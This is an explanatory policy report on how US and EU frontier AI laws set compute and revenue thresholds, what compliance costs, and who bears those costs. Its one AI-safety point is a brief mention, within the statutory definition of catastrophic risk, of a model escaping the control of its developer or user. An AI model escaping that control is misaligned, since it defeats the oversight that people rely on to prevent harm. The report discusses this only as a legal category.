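# Designing AI obligations that scale with developer size without creating loopholes

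## Size thresholds in AI law and where they stand

A size threshold in AI law is a number above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty. Governments began setting these thresholds in 2023 to reach the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models while leaving most others alone. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted one, and a federal bill that would override the three state laws is pending in Congress. Thresholds may measure the computation used to build a model, the developer's revenue, or the developer's spending on AI. A law with more than one threshold sorts developers into tiers, each with its own set of duties. The American laws place a few duties on anyone who trains a very large model and more on those who also run a large business.

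The American laws cover only what they call catastrophic risk, so a biased hiring tool falls outside them however large the company that sells it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California and Illinois use almost the same wording. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

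### Training compute and the terms that rest on it

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its predictions fit a large body of text, images or other data. Each adjustment takes many floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single multiplications or additions of numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and just under 12 days to perform 10^25.

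Legislators adopted compute thresholds because compute roughly predicts capability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11 percent. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the earlier advice on how to use compute, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow together as compute increases. These scaling laws let a developer forecast a model's loss before training it, and models with lower loss also turned out to translate, reason and program better. Loss is a much weaker guide to danger. No formula gives the compute at which a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon, and a better training method produces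 more capability from the same number of operations. But legislators wanted a number that a developer knows in advance and an inspector can check, and compute was available.

The American laws base their definitions on this count. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Under the California definitions on Counsel Stack, and under New York's, a developer qualifies once it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. In the state laws, a large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding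 calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

### Why lawmakers spare smaller developers

Lawmakers give two reasons for lighter duties on small developers, which are easy to confuse. One is that small developers pose less of the risk in question. If more compute makes models more capable, the models most able to contribute to a catastrophe will come from the companies that can spend the most on it. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, argued along these lines in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said the bill covers a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem."

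The other reason is ability to pay. Much of the cost of complying with these laws is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the firm's output. New York's law lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, from the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities to its plans for securing model weights. A company with $600 million in revenue has to cover the same ten topics as one with $200 billion. Franklin made this argument too, saying that smaller firms should spend their time on new technology instead of federal red tape.

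California's legislature spared small developers based on the current state of the technology, and it acknowledged that the risk could change. The findings in SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

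All three state laws would put a well-funded start-up in the lighter tier if it had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but so far had almost no revenue. Its model may be as dangerous as anyone's, so risk gives no reason to spare it. Ability to pay gives little reason either, because a company that could afford the training run can probably afford to write a safety plan. The federal bill also counts spending on AI, but it still requires a minimum revenue for the stricter tier, so this start-up would be in its lighter tier too.

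### The rules in December 2026

Two documents recur in these laws. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the developer must publish and follow. A transparency report is a much shorter public notice, issued when a model is released, that gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report.

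| Rule | Trigger | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk; no revenue test | In force; duties on these models since August 2025 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: framework, risk assessments to the state |
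| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, quarterly risk summaries, filing and fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | New York's duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
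| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 10^26 FLOP. Large: also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Pending in the House since 23 July 2026 | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and crossing it creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold does not depend on company size, so a firm of twenty people that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would face the same list of duties as Google.

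The three state laws are nearly the same, and their remaining differences are mostly of degree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them together a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate their models in all three states anyway. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the independent audit as the Illinois law's notable departure from the two laws it was modeled on. The audit requirements in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are fairly demanding. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials and may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

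A size threshold can also determine which developers face penalties, even when the duties apply to all of them. New York's act requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But its penalty clause lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue falls below the revenue threshold for that category, so it must report incidents, but the attorney general can't seek a penalty under this clause if it doesn't.

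LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the federal bill's introduction and its referral to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, both on 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had come out of committee had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act did pass, its rules would largely replace those in the state rows of the table. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the statutes it is aimed at. A company with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending would then drop out of the heavier tier. The start-up with no sales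 would stay outside it until its revenue over three years passed $50 million, a far lower threshold than $500 million in one year.

The bill's emergency power has no size test beyond compute. On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The sponsors used company size to decide who does routine paperwork, but not who is subject to the emergency power. This fits the two reasons fairly well, because ability to pay matters for a yearly audit but hardly matters when a model is about to cause a disaster.

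### How the numbers came about

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. It required companies that trained models above that threshold to report their training plans, model weight security and safety test results to the federal government. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not set a threshold for company size. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

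California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a second condition, that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Besides publishing documents, a developer would have had to be able to shut its model down completely, and would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the threshold itself, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

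Newsom then convened a working group, which published its report in June 2025. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement that report, much narrower than SB 1047 and relying mainly on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). He had objected to size thresholds in his veto message, but the new law has two of them. A badly drawn threshold matters less in SB 53 because the law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do.

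New York followed a similar path faster. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the original version, like SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue test, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates its signing to 27 March 2026.

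The federal bill grew out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of it on 4 June 2026, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the draft with the state laws and found most of the same provisions, except that the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the lighter tier, whatever the size of their models. The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill applies the basic duties to every developer of a frontier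 model and uses the $50 million floor, alongside the spending test, only for the large tier.

Over these three years, the compute threshold in American proposals has stayed the same, though training methods have improved a great deal. The accompanying test has changed from none, to the cost of the model, to the company's revenue, to revenue and AI spending together. Drafters have evidently found it easier to agree on how to define a large model than on how to define a large developer.

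### The drafter's problem

Firms can avoid any threshold that exempts small developers by staying just under it or by splitting their work between companies. A developer that ends a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under any of the American laws. It can also divide a run between two companies, or put the model in one company and the sales in another, which is why the definitions of affiliate matter so much. Thresholds can also become outdated as technology improves. If better methods let a run of 10^25 operations match what once took 10^26, developers will train dangerous models well below the threshold without intending to avoid it.

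Repairs to one of these problems tend to aggravate another. A lower compute line catches the run that stopped just short, and along with it university groups and start-ups whose models pose little of the targeted risk. A broad affiliate clause stops a company from splitting itself up, but it can also pull in a small laboratory because a large investor happens to control it. So a drafter cannot settle the number first and tidy up the definitions later. A workable order is:

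1. Estimate what the duties cost and who ends up paying, since the case for sparing small firms partly depends on it.
2. Choose what to measure.
3. Set the tiers so that duties step up gradually, with no single jump large enough to be worth dodging.
4. Write any exemptions for small firms, researchers and openly released models.
5. Decide how to count a training run, or a company, that someone has split into parts.
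6. Decide when a model built from another model brings duties with it.
7. Provide a way to change the numbers as training gets cheaper.
8. Try the draft on a range of realistic developers before anyone votes on it.

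## Estimating compliance costs and who ends up paying them

The case for sparing small developers rests partly on what they can afford, so a drafter needs at least a rough estimate of what the duties cost. Published figures for AI rules range from tens of thousands of dollars per firm to tens of billions of euros for a whole economy. Most of that spread comes from differences in what was counted, and many of the estimates came from people with a stake in the answer. A drafter does better to add up the individual costs and use the published figures as a check.

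### Building the estimate

The fixed costs come from writing the safety framework, reviewing it every year, setting up incident reporting and, in Illinois, hiring an auditor. Other costs recur with each model, such as extra safety tests and the transparency report. The American laws impose few costs that grow with the number of users, such as staff to read reports of misuse.

Let F be the yearly fixed cost, m the cost per model, M the number of models released in a year, u the cost per user and U the number of users. The total is

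C = F + mM + uU

and the burden on a developer with yearly revenue R is C/R. Suppose that F is $3 million, each model adds $500,000 and each user adds one cent. These are round numbers to show the arithmetic.

| Yearly revenue | Models a year | Users | Fixed cost as share of revenue | All costs as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1 | 200,000 | 15% | 17.5% |
| $500 million | 2 | 5 million | 0.6% | 0.81% |
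| $20 billion | 8 | 500 million | 0.015% | 0.06% |

Counting only fixed costs, the smallest developer's burden is a thousand times the largest developer's. Including the other costs lowers the ratio to about 290, because the largest developer releases more models and has far more users. A drafter can therefore even out the burden somewhat without any threshold by requiring less paperwork and more work that grows with the business.

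A revenue threshold limits compliance costs as a share of revenue. If the heavier duties cost $3 million and apply only to firms with at least $500 million in revenue, no firm spends more than 0.6 percent of its revenue on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. At a cost of $3 million, the change lowered the maximum burden from 3 percent of revenue to 0.6 percent. A legislature that expects a $3 million cost and won't accept a burden above 1 percent of revenue needs a threshold of at least $300 million.

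For a company that relies on investors' money, spending is a better guide than revenue to whether it can bear compliance costs, and revenue can be misleading. A developer that only just enters the FRONTIER Act's large tier averages about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending over the bill's 36-month window. A $3 million compliance cost would equal 18 percent of its annual revenue but only 0.9 percent of its annual AI spending.

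### Duties that developers already perform

The estimate should count only what a developer spends beyond what it would have spent without the rule. For the leading labs, this added cost may be small. In a letter supporting SB 53, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models improve, and its system cards, which document each model's capabilities and limits. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

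SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a system card, so the duty costs next to nothing for companies that already publish one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones that mirrored industry practice, like SB 53, became law, while more ambitious ones failed.

Some of the work is new, though:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents by a deadline.
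- In California, large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.
- Large developers there must also run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and update the person who raised one every month.
- In Illinois, large developers must pay for a yearly audit.

A lab could once drop a voluntary commitment when it became inconvenient. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it will probably spend more on checking that it follows the framework. Estimates that count only the hours spent writing documents leave out this cost.

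Cost estimates depend heavily on what labs are assumed to spend without the law. Anthropic also warned in its letter that, without it, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If so, today's voluntary spending is too high a baseline. The law then costs more than an estimate based on current spending, but its benefit is also larger, because it preserves work that would have stopped. An advocate can't fairly use current practice to argue that the law is cheap while also arguing that it is needed to prevent backsliding.

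A newer developer has to write its first framework and build its first incident process, so it pays nearly all of the fixed compliance cost, F. An established lab already has some of these practices and pays only a fraction. An estimate based on the leading labs will therefore be too low for the firms that a size threshold is meant to help.

The audit is the hardest item to price, and Illinois will produce the first real prices. Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must check both the developer's compliance and its internal controls, and must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few such auditors exist. The July 2025 version of SB 53 postponed audits until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow, and later amendments removed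 them. New York also dropped an audit requirement, after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

### Published estimates

The best-known figures concern the EU AI Act, and most of them estimate the cost of duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides which students a school admits, rather than duties on frontier models. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), prepared for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. The Commission's own *Impact assessment* gave lower estimates of €6,000 to €7,000 per application to comply and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify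 compliance.

Mueller estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that compliance would cost a smaller firm that deploys a high-risk system up to €400,000. Mueller wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and applying the 17 percent only to those reduces the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. Many firms would also pay less than 17 percent because they already did part of the required work. The €400,000 figure seems to be the top estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) plus a year's maintenance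 (€71,400). Only a firm with no such system would pay that much.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said the figure rightly included the cost of quality systems, while Commission staff replied that including it was misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such systems in place. CEPS was defending its own commissioned work and the Center was arguing against the Act, but CEPS had the stronger argument about the €31 billion. The dispute over quality systems is harder to settle because small firms are the most likely to lack them.

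The Future Society, a nonprofit that was pressing for stricter rules, published a more useful estimate for large general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that internal evaluations of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five extra staff three months, at San Francisco salaries, and that the time would increase by a third for each tenfold increase in compute. It based the cost of external evaluations on expert interviews and costs in comparable industries, and set documentation and quality management at a flat €360,000.

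| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documents and quality system | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | €61m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | €0.98m | €234m | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €0.51m | €0.16m | €0.36m | €1.03m | €457m | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | €1,993m | 0.07% |

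The compliance cost rises 1.7-fold between the top and bottom rows, while the investment rises 33-fold. Compliance is a small share of the investment partly because the analysts counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, and the compliance cost is roughly 2 percent of that. The Future Society left out the cost of fixing problems the evaluations find and of any delay to the release. But its total for the toughest draft is under €1.5 million per model, and even a cost several times higher wouldn't be a serious obstacle to a company training at 10^26.

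American estimates mostly count hours. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 that it expected to cover "between zero and 15" companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. This is the lowest possible average because 15 was the most companies the bureau expected to cover. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the bureau that its total was far too low.

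Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates tend to be too optimistic. The evidence for this conclusion is thin in the case of this rule, because one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found large errors in both directions. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

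Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applies the same method to the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which included third-party audits that New York later removed. The chatbots' estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers that Rinehart takes from a California impact study, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate Rinehart quotes, it would cost at most about $1.1 million. Chatbots have no records of what compliance with a new law costs, so these figures are best read as organized guesses, though they are modest for estimates from a critic of the act.

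State legislatures have added little evidence on compliance costs. The September analysis of SB 53 sets out the arguments for and against at length but gives no figure for developers' costs. Fiscal analyses of California bills, including SB 1047, cover what the state will spend, for example on staff to receive reports, but not what developers will spend.

Cost estimates for AI laws often borrow figures from other laws. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, but that is the cost of privacy and cybersecurity rules, and the frontier laws don't apply to those businesses. Privacy rules produce large totals because they cover so many firms. California's impact study put the first-year cost of a privacy risk assessment at $6,768 per business, or $354 million for all 52,326 covered businesses. If a dozen frontier developers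 each paid $3 million, the total would be $36 million.

Based on these estimates, the routine duties in the American laws appear to cost a large developer between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million a year. The illustrative $3 million is probably high for those duties without the audit, but nobody can say yet whether it is still high with the audit included.

### Who bears the cost

The company that the law names may not be the one that ends up paying. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence, and for a cost that applies to every unit sold there is a standard result. Let a rule add t percent of the price to the cost of each unit, and let the price rise by p percent. Buyers then cut their purchases by D × p percent, where D is the elasticity of demand: the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Sellers receive t − p percent less per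 unit after the cost, so they cut output by S × (t − p) percent, where S is the elasticity of supply. The market settles where the two cuts are equal:

D × p = S × (t − p), so p/t = S/(S + D)

Buyers pay the share S/(S + D) of a compliance cost, where S is the price elasticity of supply and D is the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Sellers pay the rest. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers pay three-quarters of the cost. If S is 1 and buyers can easily switch to something else, so that D is 3, they pay a quarter.

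The formula assumes many competing sellers, but the market for frontier models has few. In the simplest textbook model of a few equal rivals, with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, buyers pay n/(n + 1) of any added per-unit cost, where n is the number of rivals. Their share is half under a monopoly and four-fifths with four labs. Other demand curves give different shares, but buyers will probably bear around half the cost of per-user duties or more.

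Most duties in these laws, however, create fixed costs. A lab that already charges the most profitable price can't recover a $3 million audit by charging more, because it would lose more from reduced sales than it gained from the higher price. The cost comes out of the lab's profits or, if it has none, its investors' money.

In the long run, fixed costs can still reach buyers by discouraging new firms from entering. In the same textbook model, firms keep entering until the last one just covers its fixed cost, so n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost. On The Future Society's figures, compliance raises the cost of entry at 10^26 FLOP by 0.07 percent, which lowers n + 1 by less than 0.04 percent. At 10^24 FLOP, it raises the cost by 1.34 percent, which lowers n + 1 by about 0.7 percent. Neither effect is large enough to remove one competitor from a market of ten. Uncertainty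 could matter more than the compliance cost itself. An investor who can't tell what an auditor will demand, or how a state will interpret an incident definition, may ask for a higher return than the expected compliance hours would justify.

Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the European rules fall disproportionately on American firms, because those firms supply most of the models Europeans use, and that this could weaken the United States against China. Nagrath writes for ITIF, which has opposed the Act from the start. Nagrath is right about who carries the legal duty, but the estimates above make it doubtful that the model rules cost enough to affect competition with China.

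### Costs that reach exempt firms

A firm below every threshold can still pay for the law, but very little of that cost comes through higher prices for using a model through an application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model. Even if a lab with $20 billion in revenue passed on the whole $3 million cost, its prices would rise by 0.015 percent, and a start-up that spends $1 million a year on access would pay $150 more.

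Contracts are a more likely channel for passing on compliance costs. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident needs to hear about it quickly, so it has reason to require business customers to notify it, keep records and restrict certain uses. Its customers then do compliance work that no statute requires of them. Customers' changes to a model raise a similar problem. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model. *More on SB 53*, written by a critic of the bill, points out that the text doesn't specify who must have made the modification. A cautious developer might therefore demand information from every firm that adapts its model, or forbid some changes. *More on SB 53* proposes adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

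Buyers' requirements can impose the same compliance costs that an exemption was meant to spare small developers. A bank or government agency that buys AI may ask every supplier for a published safety framework, because using one questionnaire is simpler than using a different one for each tier of developer. An exempt developer then has to write a framework or lose the sale.

There is decent evidence that buyers behave this way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, made websites responsible for the outside services they used to handle personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked these services on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, sites' use of them for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, and market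 concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising services, which regulators watched most closely.

The parallel with AI is reasonably close, since in both cases large customers choose suppliers partly by how safe they look to a regulator. But customer pressure should be weaker with AI, because the GDPR made websites legally responsible, while the frontier laws put no responsibility on a bank that buys access to a model. A drafter can weaken the pressure further by stating that an exempt developer satisfies public procurement rules without a framework, though private buyers could still ask for one.

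### Evidence on size and regulatory burden

Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic measured regulatory burden by firm size in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They combined data on the occupations in American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on compliance. The share averaged about 1.3 percent, rising with firm size up to around 500 employees and then falling. Fixed costs alone would make the smallest firms pay the largest share, so something else must reduce their costs. Exemptions and laxer enforcement for small firms are the obvious possibilities.

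This pattern supports using size thresholds, but it also suggests that the burden tends to fall on mid-sized firms, which are big enough to be covered but too small to spread the cost. An AI developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue is in that position. The study's percentages don't apply directly to AI developers, because it covers all regulation across the whole economy and measures cost against wages. A frontier lab spends far more on computing than a typical employer does, so compliance would be a smaller share of its total budget than of its wage bill.

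Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app usage and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

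Critics of AI regulation can fairly cite this study as proof that a fixed cost can drive small producers out of a market. It is much weaker evidence about frontier developers. An app may cost a few thousand dollars to make and earn nothing, so a small legal bill can exceed its entire value, whereas a company training at 10^26 FLOP has already committed tens of millions. The GDPR also restricted how apps could use personal data, which cut their income as well as adding paperwork, and it gave small firms little relief beyond lighter record-keeping. The study therefore shows what can happen under a rule with almost no size threshold in a market that is very cheap to enter. It would be a good warning against extending frontier duties to every company that builds on someone else's model.

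### Whether thresholds protect incumbents

Critics often call AI regulation a moat for established labs, which can absorb paperwork that would put a newcomer out of business. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told a House subcommittee that small innovators struggle most with confusing and costly compliance requirements. The objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone, as the gap between 15 percent and 0.015 percent shows, but it mostly doesn't apply to the state frontier laws, whose heavier duties start at $500 million. Even *More on SB 53*, written by a critic, concedes that exempting smaller firms arguably keeps the law from becoming a moat and could encourage new entrants to attempt very large training runs.

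The same critic's better objection is that the threshold itself can protect incumbents. A challenger pays little as it grows, then takes on the full set of duties just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Some challengers may choose to grow more slowly or sell themselves to a larger company instead. Drafters can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties more gradually. The disadvantage is fairly small, though. Using the $3 million figure, a challenger that has just crossed the threshold pays 0.6 percent of its revenue, while a rival with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.015 percent. That difference is unwelcome, but it is small compared with the incumbent's advantage in computing power and customers.

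Lobbying records give mixed support to the idea that incumbents want these laws. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and Anthropic backed SB 53. Both companies already did much of the required work, so a law that also bound their rivals would cost them little. Yet most of the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, and trade groups for large technology companies opposed SB 53 or asked for changes.

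One of those requests fits the moat theory rather well. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to SB 53's focus on large developers. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the bill should regulate models by their risk. Their argument about risk is serious, and Newsom's working group made it too. But their proposal would also have put the heavier duties on their members' smaller competitors, for whom compliance would have cost the largest share of revenue.

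The incumbency argument applies most directly to the EU's model rules, which have no revenue test. On The Future Society's figures, a firm of twenty people that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would pay about €1 million to comply. That is a lot for so small a firm, which would probably have to hire several people, but it is far less than the firm would have spent on the training run.

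## Choosing what to measure: compute, cost, revenue, spending or capability

A drafter who knows roughly what the duties cost must still choose the measure that decides who owes them. Seven measures appear in current laws and proposals: the compute used to train a model, the price of that compute, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, its headcount, the model's number of users, and the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. None of them directly measures the risk of catastrophe. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) considered using estimates of that risk as an entry test, but rejected the idea because there is little historical data and a huge number of scenarios to cover.

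### Five tests of a measure

A measure is useful to the extent that it does five things:

1. It tracks the risk, so that developers above the line are more dangerous than those below.
2. It tracks ability to pay.
3. A developer can know before training whether the law will cover it.
4. An outsider can verify the figure.
5. It is hard to manipulate, meaning that a developer can't easily change the number without changing what the law cares about.

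California has written part of this list into law. Section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the criteria it must consider include how far a person can determine, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definitions will cover them, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. The department must also prefer simple determinations.

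The statutory list does not include resistance to manipulation. The three criteria just described match those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), produced by the group that Newsom convened after his veto. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, had urged the group to add four more, including resilience to circumvention and correlation with risk. The final report kept its original three.

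California's department has no explicit duty to consider whether a measure can be manipulated. This matters because a figure can be easy to verify and still easy to manipulate. Payroll records prove how many people a company employs, but the company can lower that number by hiring contractors instead. Drafters should therefore test for manipulation separately.

### Scoring the measures

The ratings below are rough judgments, and the paragraphs after the table give the reasons for them.

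| Measure | Tracks the risk | Tracks ability to pay | Known before training | Outsider can verify | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Training cost in dollars | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Company-wide revenue | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| AI development spending | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Users | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
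| Headcount | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Tested capability | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |

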